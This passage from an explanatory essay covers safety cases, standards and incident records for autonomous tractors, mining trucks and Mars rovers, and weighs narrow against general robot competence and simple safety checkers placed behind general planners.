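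7. Operation outside the limits. Engineers work out how the machine will recognise that it has left its permitted conditions and what it should do then. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has trouble when the rain turns to sleet.
8. Verification. Engineers test, simulate or mathematically prove that the machine meets its requirements, and justify why those tests or proofs are enough.

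The stages aren't a one-way sequence. If stage 6 reveals a new danger, engineers return to the earlier stages and revise them.

At Stage 7, many designers would like to hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on this, and cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady an automated car's steering after taking over. In that time, a tractor moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 56 metres. A remote supervisor can help the tractor after it has stopped but can't replace the automatic stop.

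SACE leaves the hardest judgement, what counts as "sufficiently safe", to the engineers who use it. The guidance describes a British public consultation on self-driving cars that offered three standards: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The guidance also points out that the people who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it.

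SACE covers a single machine up to its deployment. Interactions between machines, such as three tractors sharing a field, need further analysis, and so does wear after deployment, such as worn brakes in a tractor's fourth season.

### AMLAS, for the part that learned

The tractor's detector is probably a neural network, and SACE refers engineers to a companion procedure for such parts. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

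1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. If a conventional part, such as a contact bumper, shares the job, the component may have less to prove.
2. Safety requirements. They turn each requirement into something they can measure in the network's output. In the guidance's example, a car must place pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away. The network's requirement is that the box it draws around each pedestrian is no more than 10 percent too large in any dimension.
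3. Data management. They specify, collect and check the examples. For the tractor, these should include children, people lying down, dust, low sun and every stage of the crop's growth.
4. Model learning. They train the network, test it during development and record why they chose that design.
5. Model verification. They test the finished network against its safety requirements, using examples that played no part in training it.
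6. Deployment. They install the network on the machine and test it there, with the real cameras, computer and vibration.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. A detector could find 99.9 percent of the people in a set of test images and still miss everyone lying down, if only one image in 1,000 shows such a person. For the tractor, the requirement should set a separate maximum miss rate for each kind of person at the distance from which the tractor can still stop.

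*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. The number of documents is a poor measure of the strength of a safety case. An autonomous tractor could have all 34 in order, and its case would still fail if the detector's data included no images of a person on the ground between the rows.

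AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. If the tractor's detector kept learning in the field, earlier test results would no longer apply to it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error.

### Standards and law

A company can choose to follow SACE and AMLAS. Its customers and regulators are more likely to ask about the rules below.

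| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 18497 | Partly automated and autonomous farm machinery | ISO published part 1 of the new edition in July 2024 to replace the 2018 standard |
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | The 2019 edition is current; ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, above all road vehicles | The third edition dates from 2023 |
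| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machines sold or put into service in the European Union | In force, but most of it applies only from 20 January 2027 |

The first three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The farm and mining standards reflect who controls the workplace. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) sets safety criteria for the machines and for the systems and infrastructure around them, because one company usually runs the whole mine. It doesn't cover remote control or single automated functions, according to BSI, the British standards body.

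ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) covers the machine's design and what its maker must tell the farmer, including the risks that remain. The final draft includes clauses on the operator's presence, protection from obstacles, the operating zone, monitoring and faults.

UL 4600 comes closest to SACE. This American standard requires a company to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but does not set a fixed number of test kilometres. The company chooses suitable evidence, and the assessor decides how much is enough.

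The EU regulation is law, and IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists its starting date as 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, the date before a correction. Machines that reach the market before 20 January have to meet the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The regulation has special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The maker must have an outside body assess such a function instead of certifying it alone. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. A detector that kept learning in the field would clearly fall under these rules. However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a network that stopped learning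 before sale is exempt. The tractor's detector would then need no outside assessment, even though a network that no longer learns can miss a person just as easily.

The EU changed the arrangement again in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that makers will no longer have to meet the technical requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's separate AI Act. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, under which the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission has its own machinery standards for AI, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

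A company could sell tractors under the new regulation for up to a year and a half before the regulation's detailed AI requirements apply. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, cautions that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes.

### A mine with a gate and a field without one

The chance that a machine injures someone depends on how often it encounters people and how often it then fails to stop. Cutting encounters from 100 a year to one reduces the risk as much as making the detector fail 100 times less often. The EU regulation allows the maker of an autonomous mobile machine to enclose its working area, fit devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both.

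Mines rely heavily on keeping people away. A mining company controls who enters the site, trains them and can put a transmitter on every vehicle with a driver. In Western Australia, autonomous trucks run on private roads, and the mining company Fortescue oversees more than 200 of them from a centre in Perth, according to the trade body HVIA.

The separation is never complete, because someone has to survey the ground, water the roads and repair the trucks. WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, warns in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* that mixing autonomous machines with staffed operations can add risks that conventional mining doesn't have. Its inspectors may refer to this code of practice when they order a mine to make improvements or stop work (WorkSafe WA, 2025).

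A farmer has little control over who enters a field. A square field of 20 hectares has a perimeter of about 1.8 kilometres, and a public footpath may run across it. Satellite positioning can keep the tractor inside the field, but it doesn't stop a child from walking in. The farmer can put up signs, tell the neighbours and check the paths before starting, but the safety case can't depend on the field being empty.

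| Question | Mine | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter? | Trained workers with permission | Workers, walkers, children, trespassers |
| Can the machine's software find people by radio? | Yes, if they carry a transmitter | Only the few who carry one |
| What is the main protection? | Separation | Detection and low speed |
| When is it weakest? | When people go in to repair or recover a machine | When the crop hides someone |

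### What the incident records show

The best records come from the mines of Western Australia. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), a study by Curtin University researchers, covers 998 safety-related incidents involving driverless and conventional haul trucks at one mine, dating back to 2013, when the operation began. It compares the two kinds of truck by type of incident and by what investigators found.

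The total of 998 covers safety-related events of all kinds, so it isn't an injury rate for either kind of truck. A fair comparison would have to account for the hours each kind of truck worked, the severity of each incident and the number of people nearby. Reporting can also differ, since software may log every hard stop, including ones a driver might not mention.

Even a perfect injury record would take years to become strong evidence of safety. Suppose 200 trucks each work 6,000 hours a year and kill nobody in five years. From those 6 million hours, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate is below 0.5 per million hours. A rate just under that limit would still mean about one death every 20 months for this fleet.

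Individual incidents are often more useful to an engineer. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes one, based on a report by the state regulator. A trailer that provided radio coverage failed, and two trucks stopped, as they should when they lose contact. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. As the operators tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

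The stop had worked, but it brought two people within reach of the wheels. A safety case also has to cover what happens after the truck stops, including how people approach it, how they lock it so that it can't move, and who may release it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the Manchester inspection robot, because its Safe-ROS monitor lets it drive on as soon as the stop signals end.

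At the Jimblebar mine, an unloaded autonomous truck lost its grip in wet weather and slid into the path of a loaded one. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* quotes the state's director of mine safety as saying that it happened as a weather system moved through the area. Conditions changed faster than the truck could respond, a problem that SACE addresses in stage 7. Better detection of people would not have helped, because a truck that has lost its grip can't stop for them. Separation could still have protected people by keeping them off that road.

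### Looking only for good news

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues that engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't.

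A safety case can miss a fatal hazard when the people preparing it assume the system is already safe. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. They missed the danger that caused the fire, and he called their work a paperwork exercise.

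Supporters reply that any method can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something to attack. The tractor's case assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, so a critic can ask about a child running at 3 metres per second. An assessor given only a pass mark from a brake test would have no reason to ask this. With the tractor moving at its permitted 1.6 metres per second, the detector would have to find the child 7.7 metres away. That is just within its 8-metre range for a standing adult, but leaves might hide a shorter child until 5 metres.

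Safety cases have some supporters in aviation and space. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, the most suitable way to present arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems. This is expert opinion and doesn't show that such cases prevent accidents. That would be hard to show, because nobody can run the same fleet both with and without a safety case and compare the results.

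Independent review is the usual remedy. SACE requires a review by someone who didn't work on the design, and for a high-risk machine that person may have to come from another organisation. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too, so independence isn't enough by itself. The reviewer also needs time, access to the raw data and an explicit instruction to show that the machine is unsafe.

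A safety case can also go out of date. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing a system around a safety case that changes with it, and demonstrates this on an autonomous underwater vehicle. For the tractor, a new version of the detector should reopen every claim that relied on trials of the old one. This would make it harder to reuse an old conclusion without rechecking it, though it wouldn't cure confirmation bias.

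### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with a day to spend on the tractor's safety case could ask:

- Which people might be in the field who were never in the trials, such as a child, someone asleep or someone on a bicycle?
- In the thickest crop the company allows, from what distance did the detector find the person who was hardest to detect?
- Who last measured the brakes on wet soil, and was the tractor carrying its heaviest load?
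- How many of the trials were independent, and did anyone outside the development team choose them?
- What could block or disable both detectors at once?
- How will the tractor or the farmer know that the crop has grown taller than the permitted height?
- After a stop, who can restart the tractor, and can that person see all the way around it?
- Is the software on the tractor the same version that the company tested?
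- What did the reviewer do to try to prove the tractor unsafe, and what happened?
- Who accepted the remaining risk on behalf of the people in the field?
- Which event would make the company stop every tractor it has sold, and who has the authority to give that order?

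## What the designs show about narrow and general competence

The tractor and the Mars rovers are safe partly because each does a limited job. Several companies are now building robots to do many jobs in places the robots have never been. The record of field robots offers some evidence on whether such machines could be as safe, but a robot can be narrow in one respect and general in another, so both terms need defining first.

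### Three measures of range

Competence varies along at least three axes:

- Range of tasks. A robot vacuum cleaner has one task, and a carpenter has thousands.
- Range of environments. The same vacuum cleaner works in millions of homes, as long as the floors are flat. A factory arm that can switch between 50 tools may work in only one cell.
- Handling of the unforeseen. Some systems still reach an acceptable result when something happens that their designers didn't plan for and their training data didn't contain.

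The ability to handle unforeseen situations is the hardest to measure, because the tests engineers write in advance cover only what they foresaw. Engineers can ask outsiders to set the tests, or review real surprises and identify who or what dealt with each one.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

A system can be given more authority without becoming more competent. When operators raised the planning tilt limit for AutoNav, Perseverance's driving software, they changed a setting that controlled what the software was allowed to do, but did not improve its abilities. The drives that soon ended in heavy slip showed that AutoNav now had more authority than it could use well on loose sand.

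The monitor that kept restarting the rover Spirit's computer had a worse version of the same problem, because it had no way to check whether a restart would help. By contrast, the AI model Claude drafted routes for two drives in December 2025, but rover drivers decided what to send.

A system with little competence and little authority is mostly a nuisance. A system becomes dangerous when its authority exceeds its competence. Engineers can correct this by improving the system or, usually more quickly, by restricting it.

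### How general is Perseverance?

AutoNav's one task is to reach the next waypoint without hitting anything. The rover can also drill, grind, photograph and fire a laser, but separate programs handle these tasks, each with its own checks, and people decide on most of them.

The rapid traverse of 2022 is the best evidence of how well AutoNav does its one task. Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 24 drives over 31 sols, more than in its first 13 months on Mars, and AutoNav planned 94.8 percent of that distance. The most any earlier rover had driven in 31 sols was 1,906 metres, by Opportunity.

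But people had picked the terrain to suit the software. They chose a route twice as long as the direct one because AutoNav had already worked well on similar terrain. They also set about 40 waypoints and gave up nearly all science for a month. Rankin and colleagues report that planners expected the trip to take 22 drives averaging 218 metres of progress each, and it took 24 averaging 201 metres. The close match suggests that the terrain was mostly as they expected.

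The worst surprise was a previously unknown bug in Perseverance's own software, which restarted the computer in the middle of a drive on sol 390 and put the rover into safe mode. The restart erased some of the information the rover needed for driving. People had to restore it by command, and the rover didn't drive again until sol 395.

Snowdrift Peak, the boulder field that Perseverance crossed in the summer of 2023, is better evidence about the range of environments. Tyler Del Sesto, who had worked on AutoNav for seven years, told JPL that the field was much denser than anything the rover had encountered before. He said he had thought the obstacles in tests on Earth were a little excessive until Snowdrift Peak changed his mind. The crossing showed that AutoNav could handle harder ground than it had previously encountered on Mars. It was a weaker test of how AutoNav handles unforeseen conditions,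 because engineers had deliberately built similar ground at JPL. Eight months later, the rover entered another area of boulders, and AutoNav could not find a way through.

By 11 October 2026, when Perseverance broke the off-world distance record at 45.22 kilometres, it had driven over crater floor, boulders, ripples and steep slopes. Mark Maimone, of the driving team, told Universe Today that the rover "did so by making its own decisions about the path", which is a fair description of how the path was chosen. The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* reports a broader claim by Steven Lee, the project manager, that 90 percent of the drives happen with no human intervention. This can be true only while the wheels are turning, since people plan every drive beforehand.

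The weeks before the record also show that the rover's team sets its goals. AutoNav can find a path to a rock but can't judge whether the rock is worth stopping to study. Verma recounts that on sol 1947 Perseverance was about 200 metres short of the record, which AutoNav could easily have covered in one drive. The team had found interesting rock outcrops and kept the rover there to grind and examine them, so it didn't reach the record for another 59 sols.

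| Axis | The rover's own software | The rover with its team |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Choosing paths, some laser targets and the order of the day's work | Also choosing goals, taking samples and repairing faults |
| Environments | Rock fields, small ripples and firm slopes | Also some loose or featureless ground, using new routes and settings |
| Unforeseen events | Usually stops and waits | Finds the cause and devises a new procedure |

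### Flattening a pile of rock dust

Up to 60 engineers have worked on the team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill, according to Maimone and colleagues. Much of their work is dealing with unexpected problems, such as a small one in February 2025.

The rover had drilled a core from a rock named Green Gardens. Scientists wanted to examine the powder from the hole with the SHERLOC instrument, because the powder came from deeper than the rover normally grinds and radiation might have altered it less. The powder lay in a cone about 30 millimetres high around the hole. SHERLOC's focusing mechanism had failed a year earlier, so the arm had to hold the instrument at the right distance to within half a millimetre, and the whole patch being examined had to be flat. Placing the instrument square to the side of the cone could have driven other parts of the arm into the ground.

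The engineers realised that they already had a flattening tool. The rover's arm carries a plate 78 millimetres across, attached to a pair of switches, which the rover presses gently against a rock to find exactly where the surface is. On sol 1424 the rover pressed this plate into the powder twice, once over the hole and once about 30 millimetres downhill, where most of the powder lay. The team then had the rover photograph the plate to check for stuck powder.

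To think of this, someone had to understand what the scientists wanted, how powder behaves under pressure, and that a sensor is also a flat piece of metal. The rover's software doesn't represent the plate as something that could flatten a pile, but it could still carry out the idea safely because the new procedure used a motion that engineers had already designed and tested.

In the cases of the arm's false force reading, the slow brakes and the failing memory cells, the rover or a routine review of its data revealed the problem, and people found the cause and the fix.

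People usually hand a job to the rover only after they understand it well enough to write down how to do it. For example, the rover now corrects its own position on the orbital map using a method that people designed, tested and repaired.

### Astronauts with a car

The Apollo missions had human drivers, who brought general competence to the task. Three crews drove an electric car on the Moon in 1971 and 1972. The table compares their distances and driving times, taken from AutoSpeed's *Driving on the Moon*, with Perseverance's.

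| Drives | Distance | Time spent driving | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 15 | 27.8 km | 3 h 2 min | 9.2 km/h |
| Apollo 16 | 26.7 km | 3 h 26 min | 7.8 km/h |
| Apollo 17 | 35.9 km | 4 h 26 min | 8.1 km/h |
| Perseverance, rapid traverse | 5.1 km | About 64 h | 0.08 km/h |
| Perseverance, to sol 1710 | 42.0 km | 467 h | 0.09 km/h |

The astronauts drove about 90 times as fast as Perseverance largely because their car had a higher top speed, so the difference is little evidence of better judgement. The car could reach about 13 kilometres per hour, while Perseverance can reach 0.15 because its designers chose gears for climbing. Both averaged roughly 60 percent of their top speed. If the rover had faster motors, its software would have to detect obstacles further ahead and decide sooner, and nobody has tested whether it could.

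The difference in scientific results is more informative. *The Scientific Legacy of Apollo* (Crawford, 2012) reports that the six crews collected 382 kilograms of rock and soil from over 2,000 places in a total of 3.4 days of work outside their landers. That is about one place every two and a half minutes. By dating the samples and counting craters where they came from, scientists worked out how fast craters form, and they still use the result to estimate the ages of surfaces on Mars. Perseverance had sealed 29 samples by October 2026, but no space agency had a firm plan to collect them.

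The best-known find of Apollo 17 came during a 34-minute stop at Shorty crater, according to geologist Harrison Schmitt's diary on America's Uncommon Sense. Schmitt noticed orange soil and dug a trench through it. The soil contains tiny glass spheres from a volcanic eruption 3.64 billion years ago (Wood, 2006). Mission planners had scheduled the stop, but nobody had told the crew to look for orange soil.

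The astronauts also handled faults that would have stopped a robotic rover for the day. According to the Apollo 15 pilots' report, reproduced in Working on the Moon's *LRV Performance* (2010), the front steering didn't work on the first day, so David Scott steered with the rear wheels alone. When the wheels spun in soft soil, the crew moved the car to firmer ground by hand. They could do this because the car weighs little in lunar gravity, but Spirit had no crew to move it.

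Even drivers with general competence faced danger. The pilots reported that they usually couldn't see a crater one metre wide until the front wheels were 2 to 3 metres from it, which left about a second to react at 10 kilometres per hour. Once, the rear wheels skidded sideways into a crater half a metre deep, and the car bounced off the far wall without tipping over. Scott recalled that he couldn't take his eyes off the ground even to read the instruments, so Jim Irwin read the heading to him.

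The crews' authority was also much narrower than their competence. Planners on Earth fixed the stops and the time allowed at each. They also kept the car within walking distance of the lander in case it broke down, according to the archived encyclopedia entry *Lunar Roving Vehicle*. Apollo 17's longest drive took the crew about 8 kilometres from the lander. Walking back at 4 kilometres per hour would take two hours, so the astronauts had to keep at least two hours of oxygen in reserve, much as a vehicle under ice keeps enough battery charge to return.

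Even the most famous improvisation came partly from Mission Control. Starry Night's *Moon Missions* describes how Gene Cernan accidentally knocked a fender off the Apollo 17 rover, which showered the crew with dust as they drove. Following instructions from Earth, he and Schmitt made a new one from maps, duct tape and clamps. Perseverance's engineers also improvised from a distance when they flattened the rock powder. The astronauts were more dexterous than the robot, and their radio delay was seconds instead of minutes.

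### Robots for wider conditions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the Subterranean Challenge from 2018 to 2021 to test how well robots could search underground. The final took place in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, with sections built to resemble tunnels, city basements and caves. Each team had an hour to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies of survivors, and scored a point for each one whose position it reported to within 5 metres. One person per team could supervise from the entrance, but the robots lost and regained radio contact as they moved deeper.

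The winning team, CERBERUS, used walking robots and drones to find 23 of the 40 objects. An Australian team led by the research agency CSIRO also found 23, so the organisers broke the tie by timing. These robots worked in a much wider range of environments than Perseverance does, but their task was still narrow. They explored and mapped their surroundings and recognised objects from a list the teams had received in advance.

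A score of 23 out of 40 is impressive for an hour in an unknown mine, but it wouldn't justify letting the robots declare a building empty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone is trapped in a basement, and the robots find people there as often as the winners found objects. If they find nobody, the chance that someone is there is still 4.5 percent. A rescue team should use the robots to decide where to go first and still send people or dogs to search the rest.

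General-purpose robot models are meant to widen the range of tasks as well. These are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested one, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. Robots with two arms and a wheeled base put dishes in the sink, tidied clothes and wiped up spills. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots working in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The company found that the model did better in new homes when it was trained on more homes, but acknowledged that the robots often made mistakes.

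NaVILA is a model for walking robots by researchers in California and at NVIDIA. In tests in real buildings and outdoors, published in 2025, it succeeded 88 percent of the time on 25 written instructions about where to walk, and 75 percent on the complex ones. With only 25 instructions, an 88 percent score is compatible with a true success rate of about 69 to 97 percent.

A robot can have a high success rate on single steps and still a poor one on whole jobs. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time and clearing a table takes ten steps, it will clear the table without a mistake about 60 percent of the time. Whether that matters depends on the mistakes. A robot that drops a sponge can pick it up again, but it can't undo dropping a glass on a child's foot. The task success rate doesn't distinguish these mistakes, so a safety engineer would also want to measure how often the robot does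 harm, which takes many more trials.

### The case for keeping the job small

One view is that field robots are safe mainly because they do so little. European law reflects this view by requiring control systems to keep autonomous machines within their defined task and movement space.

A small set of actions is easier to check. AutoNav can drive, steer and stop, which gives nine sequences of two actions. A household robot with 50 actions has 2,500, and engineers would have to consider whether each one could go wrong. For example, the robot might open an oven and then turn with its arm out. The geometry of AutoNav's clearance test is also manageable because it only involves where the rover's six wheels and belly will be.

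The losses and near-losses show the limits of this argument. Opportunity was doing its ordinary job when it sank into the ripple named Purgatory. Spirit was nearly lost to a fault in saving files, which is a far simpler task than driving. The underwater vehicles Autosub2 and Ran had narrow surveying tasks, and both disappeared under ice shelves. Restricting the robots' tasks did not restrict the environments they worked in. People could study the Mars rovers' problems for weeks, but not those of the vehicles under the ice, which suggests that the rovers' safety depended in good part on the general competence of people on Earth.

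If Perseverance counts as a success for narrow systems, its engineering team should count as part of the system. The rover has survived for more than five years with narrow software and engineers who can rewrite its procedures whenever the old ones stop working.

### The case for a general planner behind a checker

Lui Sha, who developed the Simplex architecture with colleagues, argued in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) that a simple, reliable component can protect a machine from faults in a complicated component. On this view, it doesn't matter how general or poorly understood the planner is, because a verified component keeps the robot's actions within limits.

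Perseverance's checks support his view. The clearance test kept simulated drives safe when a neural network ranked the paths, and the main computer can reject incorrect position estimates from a processor whose memory is failing.

These examples work because engineers can express the main dangers as numerical limits, such as the maximum safe height of a rock. In a kitchen, the same tilt of the same jug can pour water into a pan or onto a socket. A checker that measures only speed, force and joint angles would accept both. To reject the second, which could cause a fire, it would have to recognise the socket and classify pouring water there as dangerous. That probably takes another large neural network, which would be about as hard to verify as the planner.

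A checker for a general robot can still prevent many collisions and crushed fingers. It offers much less protection against harm that depends on what an object is or what a person wants. Mars rovers have a milder version of the same problem with soft sand.

### The case for general competence

No list of limits is complete, so a robot will sooner or later meet something its designers left out. In *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2012) applies this argument to scientific exploration, listing on-the-spot decisions and chance discoveries among the advantages of sending people. He quotes Steve Squyres, who led the science on the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, as saying that in under a minute a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect day. Taken literally, that makes a person about 1,500 times as efficient as a rover.

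Crawford also counts scientific papers per day on the surface, and by that measure Apollo scored more than 1,000 times as high as Spirit and Opportunity. Much of that advantage came from bringing rocks back to Earth. In his figures, the Soviet Luna probes, simple robots that returned 0.32 kilograms of soil, rank second only to Apollo in total papers. Perseverance's score would rise if a spacecraft brought the rover's sample tubes to Earth, though the rover would be no more competent.

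A field test he cites has a similar complication. At the Haughton impact crater in the Canadian Arctic, a person in a spacesuit worked far faster than a rover controlled by people in California, and the researchers estimated that humans could be 10 to 100 times as productive. But because people made the decisions in both cases, the test mostly measured the value of having hands, eyes and legs at the site.

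His comparison of distances is also out of date, because a narrow improvement in driving has closed much of the gap between astronauts and rovers. Apollo 17's crew covered in three days a distance that took Opportunity eight years. At the pace of its rapid traverse, Perseverance would cover it in about 219 sols, or a little over seven months.

The main safety question is whether a robot needs general competence on board. A Mars rover usually doesn't, because it can wait for its team to fix a problem. The team took 14 sols to find and correct the cause of the steering motors' hard stops and nearly a year to recalibrate the arm's force sensor, and the rover came to no harm in the meantime.

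The case for general competence is stronger where a robot cannot wait, but even there it would help only with some failures. If a mistaken abort command trapped Autosub2, a vehicle with an engineer's understanding might have cancelled the command and returned home, but that understanding would not have helped if the vehicle lost power. The helicopter Ingenuity had about 11 seconds between losing sight of trackable features and its last contact. A human pilot might have looked for a flatter place to land, but would still have lacked a reliable measurement of sideways speed.

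A robot that can improvise remedies could also make mistakes that its designers didn't anticipate. Perseverance's engineers catch many of their own bad ideas by reviewing commands and trying them on a second rover. A robot that had to improvise in 11 seconds would have no time for either. The evidence therefore favours fixed limits for hazards that a robot can measure, and human judgement for surprises that can wait. It gives little support to the idea that today's general models could deal safely with surprises that need an immediate response.

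### What a more general robot keeps and loses

A Mars rover is unusually easy to protect because it has few actions, can usually stop safely, moves slowly, and has a checker simpler than its planner. A robot that handles more tasks in more environments keeps some of these advantages.

| Condition | Mars rover | Walking robot searching a mine | General-purpose robot in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Yes, when driving | Mostly; it walks, looks and reports | No; it grasps, pours, pushes and opens |
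| A safe state | Usually, by standing still | Often, by lying down, but not on stairs or in water | Depends on what it is holding and who is nearby |
| A checker simpler than the planner | Yes, for the shape of the ground | Partly; footholds can crumble | For speed and force, but rarely for what an action means |
| Slow motion | Yes | No; it can fall in under a second | Possible, if the owner accepts slow work |

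Designers can restore some of what is missing by limiting what the robot is allowed to do during each job. A home robot may be able to do 50 things, but it needs only a few of them to load a dishwasher. Software outside the general model could block the rest, including using the stove and opening the front door, until a person starts a different job. The robot could still do a wide range of tasks over a week, though only a few would be available at any moment. This would make it somewhat less useful, because while loading the dishwasher it couldn't turn off the stove under a smoking pan unless someone had thought to allow it.

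The safe state also has to be worked out for each job. A robot holding an empty cup can freeze, but if it freezes while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps running, so its fallback has to be to tip the kettle upright and put it down. Someone has to show that each fallback still works if the general model has failed. If nobody can find a fallback for a job, as may be true of lifting a frail person out of bed, the robot shouldn't do that job alone.

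Low speed is the easiest condition to restore. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass hits a person with 2.5 joules of energy at one metre per second, but only about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. Moving slowly also gives people more time to step back and a monitor more time to act. But it protects people only from the robot's motion, and does not make boiling water any less dangerous if the robot spills it.
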